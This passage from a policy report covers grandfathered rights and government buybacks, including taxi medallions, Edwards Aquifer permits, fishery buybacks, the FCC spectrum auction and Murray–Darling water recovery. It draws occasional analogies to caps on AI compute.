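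Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, studied the American Clean Air Act, which exempted existing plants from pollution standards that new plants had to meet. Such an exemption makes old plants more valuable relative to new ones, so owners have a reason to keep them running. They argue that grandfathering without significant limits creates bad incentives and can't be justified as fair.

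Both sides have a point, but they seem to be arguing about different amounts of protection. The orchard owner has a good claim to enough time or money to recover an investment made in good faith. It is much harder to see why that claim should last forever, pass to whoever buys the right, and grow in value as the resource becomes scarcer.

### Tullock's transitional gains trap

The economist Gordon Tullock explained in *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975) why such privileges are hard to end even after the people who first received them have gone. He noted that many government programmes seem designed to enrich an industry, yet the people in it do no better than anyone else. He argued that the gains went to whoever was there when the programme began, and that later entrants have had to pay a higher price to get in, which offsets the gains.

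Suppose a right lets its owner earn an extra profit each year, after paying for labour, equipment and everything else. If buyers expect the profit to continue indefinitely, they will pay about

price = yearly profit / discount rate

With a yearly profit of $63,000 and a discount rate of 5 per cent, the right sells for $1.26 million. Someone who got it free has gained that full amount, while someone who buys it at that price earns 5 per cent a year, the same as on any other investment of similar risk. Customers still pay for the restriction, but the buyer makes no unusual profit from it.

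If the government now cancels the right, the buyer loses $1.26 million and the original holder keeps the money from the sale. *Is Tullock Correct about Sunday Closing Laws?* (Moorhouse, 1984) quotes Tullock as saying that the successors "usually will be injured by cancellation of the original gift". They will therefore fight to keep a policy that no longer gives them any special advantage. Cancelling the right without compensation imposes heavy losses on people who did nothing wrong, while compensating them in full means paying for a gift that someone else received.

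Announcing that the right will end in the future also hurts holders now. In the example, a right with ten years left is worth about $486,000, so the holder loses more than $770,000 on the day of the announcement. Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, describes a different approach in Dublin, where established taxi operators received new licences that they could sell to newcomers. This increased the number of taxis while giving the old operators something in return. Kay thought it reduced the problem without solving it. It also can't help a government that needs to reduce the number of rights.

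Auctioning the rights doesn't avoid the trap either. The public receives the initial gain, but the winners pay full price at the start, so they lose as much as any other buyer if the rights are later withdrawn.

### New York's taxi medallions

New York's yellow cabs show what happens when such an asset loses its value. Each cab needs a medallion, a metal plate that serves as its licence. A 1937 law limited the number of cabs to those already licensed and gave their owners transferable licences. According to the Manhattan Institute, a medallion sold for $1.26 million in about 2013, up more than 2,700 per cent since 1975, which implies a 1975 price of about $45,000 or less.

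The city also promoted medallions as solid investments, and earned about $850 million by selling 1,000 of them between 2004 and 2014, according to BNN Bloomberg's *NYC Gives $225,000 in Debt Relief to Struggling Taxi Drivers*. Buyers who expect profits to grow will pay more than the simple formula suggests. If they expect growth at a rate *g*, the price becomes the yearly profit divided by the difference between the discount rate and *g*. A profit of only $25,200 a year can then justify a price of $1.26 million if buyers expect it to grow by 3 per cent a year for ever. If they stop expecting growth, the price falls to $504,000, even if drivers are still getting as many fares as before.

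Then about 80,000 Uber and Lyft drivers arrived, followed by the pandemic. The medallions remained valid but lost their value because passengers could now get a similar ride in a car that didn't need one. Kay had written in 2004 that New York could not deregulate its cabs because doing so would wipe out owner-drivers' savings, but competition from outside the medallion system later had much the same effect.

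Many drivers had borrowed to buy their medallions. In November 2021, after a 15-day hunger strike, the city agreed to a relief plan with the drivers' union and the largest lender. PBS's *New York City announces debt relief plan for struggling taxi drivers* (2022) reported that the plan covered 3,000 drivers who owed an average of $550,000. The lender would cut each loan to at most $200,000. The city would pay $30,000 of that as a grant and guarantee the remaining $170,000. The lender presumably didn't expect to recover more than $200,000 by seizing a medallion.

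Other lenders were slower to agree. New York Focus' *‘I Don’t See No Future’* (2024) reports that hundreds of drivers were still waiting for relief in September 2024. citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Bhairavi Desai, Executive Director of New York Taxi Workers Alliance* (2025) says the programme had brought $475 million of debt forgiveness by May 2025 and about 200 loans remained. Lenders bore most of the cost of this forgiveness, but the city's grants could have cost it up to $90 million if all 3,000 drivers had taken part. The city paid after a political campaign, and the money helped people who had bought medallions many decades after others had received them free.

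### The Edwards Aquifer

The Texas legislature faced a similar choice with water and raised the cap. The Edwards Aquifer supplies San Antonio and nearby farms, and it feeds two large springs where endangered species live. Since 1904 Texas courts had followed the "rule of capture", which let landowners pump freely even if a neighbour's well ran dry. In 1993, partly to end a federal lawsuit over the endangered species, the legislature created the Edwards Aquifer Authority to issue pumping permits. *Texas Senate Bill 1477* (1993) capped total permits at 450,000 acre-feet a year until the end of 2007 and 400,000 after that.

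The Act gave permits to existing users based on what they had pumped between June 1972 and May 1993. The base period ended on the date of the final bill, so nobody could gain by pumping more after it passed. But users could claim the amount from their best single year, which inflated the total. Suppose one farm pumps 100 units and another pumps 60, and they swap each year. Together they never pump more than 160, but their best years add up to 200. According to the Texas Supreme Court's 2012 decision in *Edwards Aquifer Authority v. Day*, the Authority received some 1,100 applications claiming 834,244 acre-feet a year.

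The Authority was supposed to reduce all permits in proportion until they fitted under the cap. If it had accepted every claim, each user would have received about 54 per cent of its claim. But the Act also guaranteed minimums. Anyone who had run a well for at least three years would get at least their average yearly use, and irrigators would get at least two acre-feet for each acre they had irrigated in any one year. By 2005 the permits that the Act required came to about 549,000 acre-feet, which was above the cap, according to the Texas Legislature's *C.S.H.B. 1292 Bill Analysis*. (The court gives a total of 563,300.) The legislative committee concluded that the Authority could not meet both the cap and the guaranteed minimums.

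The 1993 Act allowed the Authority to reduce the total by buying permits and retiring them. If the total was still above 400,000 acre-feet in 2008, the Authority had to cut every permit by the same percentage. With a total of 549,000 acre-feet, the cut would have been about 27 per cent. Aquifer users were to pay for the reduction to 450,000 and split the cost of the remaining 50,000 equally with downstream river users.

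In 2007 legislators abandoned this plan. One bill would have set the cap at the sum of existing permits but kept a programme for retiring some of them if the springs needed it. The Texas Legislature's *C.S.S.B. 1341 Bill Analysis* describes another, which set the total at about 572,000 acre-feet and removed the Authority's power to buy permits to retire them. An amendment to a third bill defined 572,000 as the sum of all permits issued or pending in January 2005. That number became the legal cap, 27 per cent above the old one and 43 per cent above the level planned for 2008. By February 2012 the Authority had issued permits for 571,599.5 acre-feet. The cap is still 572,000, according to the Edwards Aquifer Authority's *Managing The Edwards Aquifer*.

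The springs kept some protection because the Authority also makes temporary cuts to pumping when water levels fall. Under the second bill, these cuts could reach 40 per cent of permitted pumping around San Antonio in a severe drought and bring total pumping down to a yearly rate of 340,000 acre-feet, and later to 320,000. Holders would keep their permits but pump less in the driest periods, without the Authority buying anything.

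The Edwards Aquifer Authority also reports that pumping stopped growing after 1997, although the region gained 670,000 people. It estimates that users pumped 2.6 million acre-feet less between 1997 and 2014 than would be expected from population growth. The Authority made this comparison itself, using its own model, but the result suggests that even a cap set to match existing rights can prevent further growth.

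### Who has to be paid

Texas also faced claims from people who got too little. Burrell Day and Joel McDaniel bought 381 acres above the aquifer in 1994 and applied to pump 700 acre-feet a year, but they got only 14. The previous owners had irrigated mainly from a lake that the well fed. Groundwater that had flowed into the lake legally belonged to the state, so using it didn't count as past use of the aquifer.

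The Texas Supreme Court agreed that 14 was the correct figure under the Act. But it also held that landowners have a property interest in the groundwater beneath their land, and that the government can't take it for public use without adequate compensation. The court did not decide whether the Authority had taken Day's water, and sent the case back to a lower court for more evidence. The answer depends on how much the owner loses, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the kind of regulation. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, the court saw compensation as a way to ensure that the problems of a limited water supply "are shared by the public, not foisted onto a few".

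Glenn and JoLynn Bragg, who grew pecans in two orchards, took the argument further. The Authority refused a permit for one orchard and limited the other to 120.2 acre-feet a year. A trial court awarded them $732,493. In 2013 an appeals court agreed that the Authority had taken their property but ordered a new calculation of what it owed. For the orchard with the limited permit, compensation was to be the difference between the land's value with unlimited water just before the Act took effect and its value with 120.2 acre-feet just after, according to Iowa State University's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation. A jury then awarded $2.5 million, according to Texas A&M AgriLife's *Jury Awards $2.5 Million to Braggs* (2016). Interest brought the total to more than $4 million, according to Williams Mullen's *Texas Groundwater Case Opens New Front in Regulatory Takings Claims*.

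These rulings came after 2007, so they can't have caused the legislature to raise the cap. But the Braggs had sued in 2004, and the second bill would have blocked lawsuits over its permit totals until 2012, so its drafters probably had litigation in mind. *Day, Bragg, and Regulatory Takings* (2014) suggests that such claims may make regulators hesitate to withhold permits. Regulators have a strong reason to issue too many permits if they fear lawsuits from people they refuse and political trouble from people whose permits they cut.

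The wording of the 1993 Act weakened the regulator's position. The legislature wrote that it "intends that just compensation be paid" if the Act caused a taking of private property. Williams Mullen thinks this gave the Braggs an advantage that plaintiffs in other states may lack. The legislature also made the permits last indefinitely and barred the Authority from forcing owners to sell it their groundwater rights.

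Congress took the opposite approach in two federal laws. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, which created tradable sulphur dioxide allowances, define an allowance as a limited authorisation to emit. They state that it is not a property right and that the government keeps the power to terminate or limit it. Under the Magnuson–Stevens Act, the main American law on sea fishing, the government may likewise revoke, limit or modify an individual fishing privilege, and the holder has no right to compensation.

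Such wording can also weaken Tullock's trap by lowering the price that later buyers pay. Suppose buyers think there is a chance *h* each year that the government will cancel a right without compensation. They will then pay about

price = yearly profit / (discount rate + *h*)

With a yearly profit of $63,000, a discount rate of 5 per cent and a 5 per cent yearly chance of cancellation, the price of a right is $630,000, compared with $1.26 million if there were no chance of cancellation. A buyer who loses the right therefore loses half as much, and has earned 10 per cent a year in the meantime for taking the risk. But the price falls only if buyers believe the government would cancel rights.

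They have some reason for doubt. Congress has funded buybacks of fishing rights despite denying that their holders have any claim to compensation, and New York helped its taxi drivers without a court ordering it to. A clause that denies compensation removes the legal duty to pay, but governments may still pay out of sympathy for people who have lost their savings or to win the votes of a well-organised industry. Such a clause also works best for rights that the government itself creates. Texas landowners had a claim to their groundwater before the permits existed, so making the permits revocable might not have protected the state from claims based on the land. A compute permit could be revocable in the same way as a sulphur allowance, but the companies would already own their chips.

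### How much security holders need

The main argument against revocable rights is that secure ones encourage investment and care. A pecan grower who might lose his water won't plant trees that take years to bear. A fisherman with a lasting share of the catch has a reason to leave young fish in the sea, because he can catch them later. In an open race, he would be leaving them for his rivals. Good evidence supports at least part of this argument. Costello and Grainger's review of earlier research concludes that tradable quotas in fisheries and groundwater slow extraction, help stocks recover and generally leave users better off.

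But a right can protect its holder from other users without protecting him from a lower cap. A fisherman needs to know that nobody else will take his part of the catch, but he doesn't need a promise that the total catch will never fall. If his right is a share of the total, a cut that lets the stock recover may leave him with more fish in a few years.

The argument that secure rights encourage care is also much weaker when the damage falls on other people. A power company with permits to emit sulphur dioxide gains little from cleaner air, so secure permits won't make it want fewer of them. The same is probably true of AI compute, since most of the harm from using too much would fall on people who hold no permits. Secure compute rights would encourage companies to build data centres, and the more they built, the more they would lose if the cap later had to be lowered.

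## How a buyback works and what it retires

When a government buys back rights to a resource, use may fall by much less than the amount bought, because holders are most willing to sell the rights they use least.

### Running a reverse auction

In a reverse auction, one buyer takes the lowest of several sellers' offers. This is the most common way to set prices in fishery buybacks, according to Squires, Joseph and Groves in *Buybacks in fisheries*.

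The buyer first decides who may sell. It needs a register of rights and holders, and it often adds conditions. For example, a New England programme in the 1990s bought boats that caught groundfish (cod, haddock and other fish that live near the sea floor). Owners had to show that groundfish had brought in at least 65 per cent of their fishing revenue in three of the four years from 1991 to 1994.

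Eligible holders then submit offers, usually sealed. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* recommends considering whether holders may withdraw an offer, since binding offers discourage them from naming unrealistic prices just to see what happens. The buyer ranks the offers by a measure such as price per boat, per tonne of boat or per unit of past catch. It may also set a reserve price, the most it will pay. Texas calculated a reserve price for each shrimp licence and bought first from the owners whose offers were furthest below it.

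The buyer accepts offers in order until it reaches a limit. If the limit is a budget, taxpayers know the cost in advance but not how much the programme will retire. If it is a quantity target, they know how much will be retired but not the cost. The buyer then pays the sellers and cancels the rights. In fisheries it also has to decide what happens to the boats. If it buys only the licence, the owner can take the boat to another fishery, and if it buys only the boat, the owner may be able to use the licence on a better boat. New England sellers had to give up all their federal fishing permits and scrap the boat, sink it or convert it to a non-fishing use.

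Suppose a government runs such an auction on the river with 1,000 units of rights, 800 units of pumping and a safe level of 700. Four farms each offer a right to 100 units. The other holders have rights to 600 units, pump 500 and don't want to sell.

| Farm | Units offered | Asking price per unit | Units actually pumped | Cost per unit of pumping ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | $50 | 20 | $250 |
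| B | 100 | $120 | 80 | $150 |
| C | 100 | $200 | 100 | $200 |
| D | 100 | $350 | 100 | $350 |

To retire 300 units, the government accepts the offers from A, B and C. If it pays each farm its asking price (a pay-as-bid auction), the bill is $37,000. In a uniform-price auction, every seller gets the same price per unit. If the lowest rejected offer, D's $350, sets that price, the bill is $105,000.

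The difference is smaller in practice because farms ask for different prices under each rule. When farm A is paid what it asks, it has a reason to guess the highest price the government will accept and ask for slightly less, even if it would have sold for $50. Under the uniform price, asking for more can't raise A's payment and might lose it the sale. A uniform price therefore encourages honest offers from sellers with one right, but not from those with several.

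### Why each further unit costs more

Under pay-as-bid, the first 100 units in the example cost $5,000, the next 100 $12,000 and the third 100 $20,000. Cheap offers come from holders who earn little from their rights. Fishing programmes have often attracted old boats in need of repair, whose owners were close to retiring anyway. Once these owners have sold, the buyer has to pay enough to persuade holders with profitable businesses to sell.

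The increase is steeper under a uniform price, because raising the price for the last seller raises it for all the others. If the government wanted only 200 units, C's offer would set the price at $200 per unit, for a total of $40,000. Buying 300 units instead adds $65,000, or $650 for each extra unit, although C asked for only $200 per unit.

The buyback also makes the remaining rights more valuable. Fewer boats share the fish, so each licence earns more and its owner wants a higher price for it. American fisheries officials found in New England that they could buy a boat for about one year of its gross revenue. That figure is useful for a first estimate, but it will probably be too low for a programme that also has to buy out many owners who didn't already want to leave.

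Buying in several rounds lets holders learn what a reasonable price is and lets the government adjust its terms. Officials in British Columbia are believed to have retired many more salmon licences this way between 1998 and 2000, and at lower cost, than one round would have allowed. But holders who know that another round is coming can wait for a better price. An Italian programme for swordfish boats discouraged waiting by paying less to owners who joined late.

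### Slippage

Slippage is the difference between the rights retired on paper and the fall in actual use. Pumping on the river exceeds the safe level by 100 units, so the government buys 100 units of rights to eliminate the excess. It buys the cheapest ones, which belong to farm A, but farm A pumps only 20 units. After the purchase, holders have 900 units of rights, and pumping has fallen by only 20 units to 780, which is still 80 above the safe level.

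More generally, if a government buys *q* units from holders who use a fraction *f* of their rights, then at first

fall in use = *q* × *f*

and the cost of each unit by which use falls is the price of a right divided by *f*. Farm A's water looks cheapest at $50 a unit, but at *f* = 0.2 it costs $250 for each unit that stays in the river. B's costs $150.

Even the 20-unit cut in use may not last. The remaining holders still have 120 units of latent rights, and if they sell just 20 of these to farms that will pump the water, use returns to 800. If all 120 come into use, pumping reaches 900, more than before the buyback. The buyback can itself encourage the use of latent rights by making rights scarcer and giving cash to people who know how to farm. Squires and colleagues report that owners in an Australian trawl fishery seem to have sold latent licences to the government and invested the money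 in boats they were actively using.

The government could instead rank offers by the cost of ending actual use. It would then buy from B and C for $32,000, cutting pumping by 180 units, to 620. This is much better value at first, and it brings pumping below the river's safe level. But holders would still have 800 units of rights, 180 of them latent, so pumping could climb back to 800.

Buying idle rights therefore saves little water now, and if active rights are bought instead, holders of idle rights can start pumping and offset the savings. A buyback can by itself keep lawful pumping at a safe level only if it brings total rights down to 700. In the example, this means buying 300 units, three times the overuse.

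A government that can't afford this has to restrict the latent rights it doesn't buy. It could ban their sale, require permission to start using a long-idle right, or enforce an annual limit on total pumping. It also needs to stop issuing new rights and keep sellers from coming back. Some holders will object with good reason, since a farmer may have kept an unused right as insurance against drought. But if these holders can start pumping whenever they like, they may offset the reductions the government paid other farms to make.

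Idle rights don't always stay cheap, either. In 2007 an Alaskan longline fishery retired three vessels and 12 licences and permits with a $36 million loan. In 2013 it bought out one latent permit for $2.7 million, according to Holland, Steiner and Warlick (2017) in *Can vessel buybacks pay off*.

### Evidence from fishing fleets

Governments have bought back fishing boats and licences in Europe, North America, Asia and Australia. *Do fishing vessel buyback programs work* (Holland, Gudmundsson and Gates, 1999) compared programmes in several countries and found that their aims were usually similar, but their designs varied widely and these differences had important effects on the results.

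The clearest evidence on re-entry comes from *Commercial Fisheries* (2000), a study of buybacks in three fisheries by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress. In New England, the government spent $24.4 million on 79 boats that had caught about 15 million pounds of groundfish in 1996, or 19 per cent of the total. There was little slippage at first because these boats were active.

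But the fishery had 1,763 commercial permits in 1996, and the holders of 691 of them landed no groundfish that year. The programme did nothing to stop these holders from fishing. By 1998, 62 previously inactive boats had begun catching groundfish. Judged by length, tonnage and engine power, their combined fishing capacity was more than two-thirds of what the government had bought.

The two-thirds figure often repeated in reports of this programme measures what the boats could catch. In 1998 they landed 1.5 million pounds, about a tenth of what the retired boats had caught. GAO also found that sellers had used their buyback money to buy eight boats, which they were using to catch groundfish. Under the new owners, these boats' combined catch rose from 0.8 million pounds to 1.5 million. Within a few years, the two groups together had reversed about 15 per cent of the reduction in catch, a modest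 loss, though a much larger one remained possible.

Few of the sellers had left fishing. GAO reached 54 of the 73 participants by telephone, and 22 of them still worked mainly in the groundfish fishery. Another nine had moved to the lobster fishery, which was also overfished in much of its area.

Washington State's salmon buybacks show that a reduction in fishing can last for reasons unrelated to the programme. The state bought 827 permits between 1995 and 1998 and did little to keep others out. Fishing didn't recover, because salmon had become scarce and prices had fallen. In 1998, the holders of 892 of the remaining 1,530 permits caught nothing, and GAO warned that they could return if conditions improved. Some of the fishing had also moved to Oregon and Alaska, where GAO found 229 sellers still catching fish. Those in Oregon had increased their salmon catch by more than 70 per cent since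 1994.

The reduction held better in the Bering Sea, where Congress arranged in 1998 to remove nine of the 30 factory trawlers that caught pollock, at a cost of about $90 million. The law kept new trawlers out and encouraged the owners of the other 21 to form a cooperative and divide the catch among themselves. Previously, each owner had wanted a bigger, faster ship to catch fish before the others did. With a guaranteed share, owners had no reason to race, and in 1999 they left four more trawlers idle and still caught their full allocation.

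GAO recommended that future buybacks keep sellers from returning to overcrowded fisheries, restrict the use of idle permits and reduce the incentive to race for fish. It also criticised the fisheries agency for rarely checking whether its buybacks had worked. The agency had evaluated only the New England programme, where the law required an evaluation.

### The Pacific groundfish buyback

In 2003 a buyback on the American west coast permanently retired 91 trawlers and 239 fishing permits for $46 million. Taxpayers provided $10 million. The government lent the other $36 million, and the remaining fishermen had to repay it over 30 years through fees on their landings.

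The auction divided each offer by the boat's average yearly revenue in its three best years between 1998 and 2001, and ranked the lowest scores first. A boat that earned $300,000 a year and asked for $450,000 would score 1.5 and rank ahead of one that earned $50,000 and asked for $100,000, which would score 2. This ranking drew in active boats, and owners could not improve their scores by fishing more after 2001, because later revenue did not count. After the auction, when the fishermen who would have to repay the loan knew what it would buy, they voted on whether to go ahead, and more than 85 per cent approved.

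Officials also set 2003 as the cut-off for a future system of individual quotas, so catches after that year would not earn anyone a larger share. When the quotas took effect in 2011, the remaining permit holders received the shares that would otherwise have gone to the retired boats. Those shares made up more than 40 per cent of the total for valuable species such as petrale sole and northern sablefish.

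The buyback therefore retired boats and permits but not the right to catch the fish, which passed to the boats that remained. Reducing the catch required separate limits on the total. A buyback of this kind doesn't reduce use of the resource by itself, but it can make a struggling industry profitable, and a profitable industry may accept tighter rules more readily.

By the industry's own measure, the programme probably paid off. Holland and colleagues estimated that between 2011 and 2014 the extra quota brought the fleet an average of $5.25 million a year after running costs such as fuel and wages, or $2.37 million after also subtracting fixed costs such as equipment. Valued at the price for which fishermen sold quota to each other, it was worth $4.08 million. Holland and colleagues argue that the true gain lies between $2.37 million and $5.25 million. The midpoint, $3.81 million, would cover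 the $2.88 million a year needed to repay the groundfish part of the loan on time.

Holland and colleagues did not estimate what would have happened without the buyback. Some boats might have left anyway once owners could sell their quotas. Outside the fishery for whiting, a hake-like fish caught in bulk, the number of active boats fell from 119 in 2009 to 83 in 2014 with no further buyback. But that fall came years after the 2003 buyback, which Dale Squires, in a 2010 review that Holland and colleagues cite, credited with taking the fishery from economic crisis to profitability in the meantime.

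### Buybacks that people expect

People who expect a buyback may create some of the excess that it later removes. Earlier critics had argued that boats tend to gradually return to a fishery after a buyback. Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2005), in *Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries*, extended this criticism to the period before a buyback. As Squires and colleagues summarise the argument, fishermen who expect a buyback have a reason to acquire boats even when fishing alone offers a poor return.

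Suppose a boat costs *K*, and its future profits and resale value are worth *R* today. Without a buyback, it is worth buying only if *R* is greater than *K*. If the owner expects, with probability *p*, to get an extra payment *B* from a buyback in *T* years, and the discount rate is *r*, the condition becomes

*R* + *pB* / (1 + *r*)^*T* > *K*

A boat that costs $500,000 and has an *R* of $400,000 is not worth buying on its own. But a 50 per cent chance of an extra $300,000 from a buyback in five years is worth about $118,000 today at a discount rate of 5 per cent, which makes the boat worth buying. The expected buyback acts as a subsidy for adding to the fleet. If 60 owners each buy a boat for this reason and the government later buys back 90, the fleet is only 30 boats smaller than if the government had never raised the prospect of a buyback.

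Where no new rights can be added, people who expect a buyback can still hold on to rights they would otherwise have dropped. About 180 Washington salmon fishermen let their permits lapse between 1994 and 1998 without being paid. Some would presumably have kept renewing if they had been confident of another buyback. Expecting public money can also discourage an industry from solving its own problem. Norwegian boat owners reportedly had a preliminary plan to finance a buyback themselves and shelved it when they learned the government was willing to pay, though *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* describes the evidence for this as anecdotal.

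A government could avoid the problem if it convinced everyone that it would never pay for rights or equipment acquired after a certain date. In the example, *p* would then be zero for any new boat. Like the base period for free rights, the date has to fall before anyone expects the policy. If records of use help decide who can sell, the government must also ignore any use after that date.

But the promise is hard to believe, because if the fleet grows too large again, the government will face the same struggling fishermen and overfished stocks that led it to pay the first time. Economists call this a time-consistency problem: the best policy to announce today may not be one the government will want to carry out later. British Columbia held five separate buybacks of salmon boats or licences, so its fishermen could reasonably have expected each one to be followed by another. Clark, Munro and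 colleagues conclude in *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative* that replacing limited licences with individual transferable quotas can't be relied on to remove the problem entirely.

A law that made the remaining holders pay for any later buyback would be more convincing than a promise, because undoing it would take a new vote. It would also give owners less reason to add boats, since they might have to help pay for the buyback. Like boat owners who expect a buyback, companies that came to expect one for AI compute would have a reason to install more chips than they needed.

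### The broadcast spectrum auction

In the largest of these reverse auctions, held in 2016 and 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) paid television stations to give up their licensed frequencies and sold the frequencies to mobile phone companies and others. The stations received $10.05 billion, according to the Benton Institute's *The Incentive Auction "By the Numbers"* (2017). The auction cleared 84 megahertz of spectrum, of which the FCC sold 70 as licences. Of the 175 winning stations, 145 agreed to give up their frequencies without getting a channel in another band, according to Gary Epstein, an FCC official. Most of the others moved to less valuable frequencies.

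The FCC used a descending clock auction, in which the buyer starts with a high price and lowers it round by round. A holder that refuses the current price drops out and keeps its right. IEEE ComSoc's *T-Mobile & Dish Networks Dominate $19.8B FCC Auction* (2017) describes the bids falling until the FCC had the licences it needed. The method is easy on sellers because they only have to accept or refuse each price, without guessing what others will ask or working out the lowest price they would accept.

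A falling-price auction works less well when one owner has several rights to sell. Suppose five stations are worth $10 million, $20 million, $30 million, $40 million and $60 million to their owners, and the government needs any three of them. As the price falls, the $60 million station drops out, then the $40 million one. Three are left, so the auction stops at $40 million and the government pays that amount for each station, or $120 million in total.

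Now suppose one company owns both the $10 million station and the $30 million station. If it sells both, it gains $30 million on the first and $10 million on the second, for a total of $40 million. If it withholds the $30 million station, only four stations take part and the auction stops when the $60 million station drops out. The company sells its cheaper station for $60 million, gains $50 million and keeps the other. The government now pays $180 million for three stations, and the public loses a station worth $40 million instead of one worth $30 million. An owner with only one station could not profit this way, because withholding it would leave nothing to sell at the higher price.

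*Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025) examines this incentive in the FCC's auction, where many stations belonged to owners with more than one licence. The paper estimates what each station was worth and simulates the auction with and without strategic withholding. In the simulations, withholding raised payments to stations by between 13.5 and 42.4 per cent, and even the low figure is a large sum in an auction of this size. The range is wide because the result depends heavily on the assumptions, and a simulation can't prove what any particular owner intended.

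A buyer could require each owner to offer all its eligible rights or none. In the example, the company would then offer both stations, since selling both is better than selling neither. But an owner with one right it can't do without might stay out. A reserve price would limit the damage from withholding, but it might leave the government short of its target. Withholding is likely to be worst where a few firms hold most of the rights, as could happen with AI compute because ownership of the chips is concentrated.

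### Who pays

Taxpayers fund most buybacks, including Australia's purchases of river water. The usual justification is that the public issued too many rights and will benefit when the resource recovers. Public money is also the quickest to arrange, because holders don't have to agree among themselves. But it gives holders the strongest reason to expect another buyback, and it can reward the remaining users twice. In a fishery, for example, they get less crowded waters and more valuable licences without paying for either.

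Squires and colleagues suggest that, in principle, each group should pay in proportion to what it gains. When a buyback mainly raises the profits of those who stay, they should pay most of the cost. For example, a 2005 buyback of Alaskan crab boats retired 25 vessels for $97 million, and the remaining fishermen were to repay the whole amount over 30 years. Users who pay also have a reason to care whether the programme is good value, as the Pacific groundfish fishermen had when they voted on theirs.

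Collecting from the right people is harder. The Pacific programme charged a fee of 5 per cent on all groundfish that trawlers landed. Whiting boats paid an average of about $1.9 million a year from 2011 to 2014, although the buyback had given them extra quota worth only about $0.6 million. The rest of the groundfish fleet paid $1.4 million and got quota worth $3.5 million. Quota owners who sold their quota for the year paid no fee directly, while the buyers paid for both the quota and the fee. Holland and colleagues suggest charging quota owners instead. Fees on landings have the advantage that fishermen owe less in a bad year, but this can slow repayment. Delays in setting up the Pacific fee added about $4.2 million of interest to the groundfish debt before repayment began. Until 2010, the fees covered only the interest.

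New entrants can fund a buyback if they value the resource more than its present users do. Mobile companies and other bidders offered $19.8 billion for the spectrum that television stations had given up for $10.05 billion. The FCC set aside $1.75 billion to help stations change channels, and $7.3 billion went to reducing the federal deficit. But the FCC was moving spectrum from one use to another and could resell most of what it bought. A government trying to end over-allocation has to retire the rights it buys, so it has nothing to sell to new entrants.

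It can still make newcomers retire rights as a condition of entry. When the Pacific groundfish fishery closed to new boats in 1994, ten large ships that caught and processed whiting did not qualify for permits. To stay, each had to buy the permits of smaller boats, under a formula based on length and tonnage. They bought an average of 11 permits each, at a cost of about $1.5 million per ship, without any taxpayer money.

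Italy went further and required anyone building a new trawler to scrap one at least 20 per cent larger. On the river, a similar rule would make a newcomer buy and surrender 120 units of existing rights to get 100. The total would shrink with every trade, but every right would have to change hands about twice before the total fell from 1,000 units to 700. The Italian rule measured trawlers only by tonnage. The average boat became smaller, but the rule had less effect on engine power.

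## Buying water back in Australia's Murray–Darling Basin

Since 2007 the Australian government has been recovering water rights in the Murray–Darling Basin by buying them from irrigators and by paying for more efficient irrigation. By the end of 2019 it had recovered about 2,100 gigalitres (a gigalitre is a billion litres, or 1,000 megalitres) a year, or around 20 per cent of all surface water rights, according to Whittle, Galeano and colleagues in *Economic effects of water recovery in the Murray–Darling Basin*. The government has nearly reached its main target, but the last purchases have been slow and expensive, and it may soon have to recover several hundred gigalitres more.

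### How the rights work

Entitlements in the Basin are shares, so the water they yield varies. Each season officials announce an allocation, the volume an entitlement yields that year, based on how much water the dams hold. A farm with an entitlement to 100 megalitres might get 100 in a wet year and 30 in a dry one. Its owner can sell the entitlement permanently, or keep it and sell one year's allocation to a neighbour.

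The government transfers the entitlements it buys to the Commonwealth Environmental Water Holder instead of cancelling them. This official receives yearly allocations as an irrigator would and uses the water for rivers and wetlands. Some entitlements yield more reliably than others, so the government measures the water it has recovered by average yield. An entitlement to 100 megalitres that yields 60 in an average year adds 60 to the total.

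The buyback followed the Cap on diversions, which the Basin's governments agreed on in 1995. The Cap left unused "sleeper" and little-used "dozer" licences in place, and trade let their holders sell the spare water. Suppose entitlements add up to 1,000 units and the Cap limits diversions to 800. While holders leave 200 units in the dam, officials can announce a full allocation and total use stays at 800. Once those holders sell their water to farms that pump it, officials have to cut every allocation to 80 per cent. A farm that has always used its full 100 units now gets 80 and has to buy the other 20, perhaps from the holder of a sleeper licence.

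A working limit on total diversions also changes the effect of slippage. In New England's groundfish fishery, holders of idle permits could partly undo a buyback by catching more fish. In the Basin, an irrigator who sells an entitlement can keep farming by buying allocations each year, and Whittle and colleagues think some sellers probably planned to do this. But those allocations must come from other irrigators, so the seller's purchases raise the price of water while total use stays within the limit.

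### The targets

The Millennium Drought of the early 2000s persuaded the federal and state governments that the Basin needed a single plan. Parliament passed the Water Act in 2007, and the Basin Plan followed in 2012. Past use exceeded the plan's sustainable diversion limits, so governments agreed to recover 2,750 gigalitres a year, about a fifth of the water then available to farms and towns, according to the Productivity Commission. The plan provided for another 450 gigalitres to achieve "enhanced environmental outcomes".

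In 2018 the government reduced the main target to 2,075 gigalitres, on the understanding that the states would complete projects to get similar environmental results with less water. The original total of 3,200 gigalitres now has four parts.

| Part of the plan | Gigalitres a year | Method | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | 2,075 | Purchases and irrigation upgrades | 99.5 per cent recovered by 2025 |
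| Southern offset projects | 605 | State works and changes to river operation | Expected shortfall of 255 to 355 |
| Northern measures | 70 | Environmental works and better management | Little progress on several by late 2024 |
| Extra environmental water | 450 | Upgrades only at first, purchases allowed since 2023 | More than 380 by mid-2026 |

The Premier of South Australia's *Huge milestone proves Murray Darling Basin Plan is back on track* gives the figure for the main target, and Country News' *Basin plan faces funding and climate challenges* gives the expected shortfall.

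Support for purchases has changed with the government. Officials first bought entitlements through open tenders. In 2015 Parliament limited how much surface water the government could buy, and officials switched to buying directly from individual holders. The Australian National Audit Office found that the water department had no framework for getting the best value from these deals. The department never paid more than its valuers' highest figure, but it negotiated the price in only one deal.

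In 2020 the government promised to buy no more water. The next government opened a new tender in March 2023. That December, Parliament removed the 2015 limit by passing the *Water Amendment (Restoring Our Rivers) Act 2023*.

### Why governments chose the dearer method

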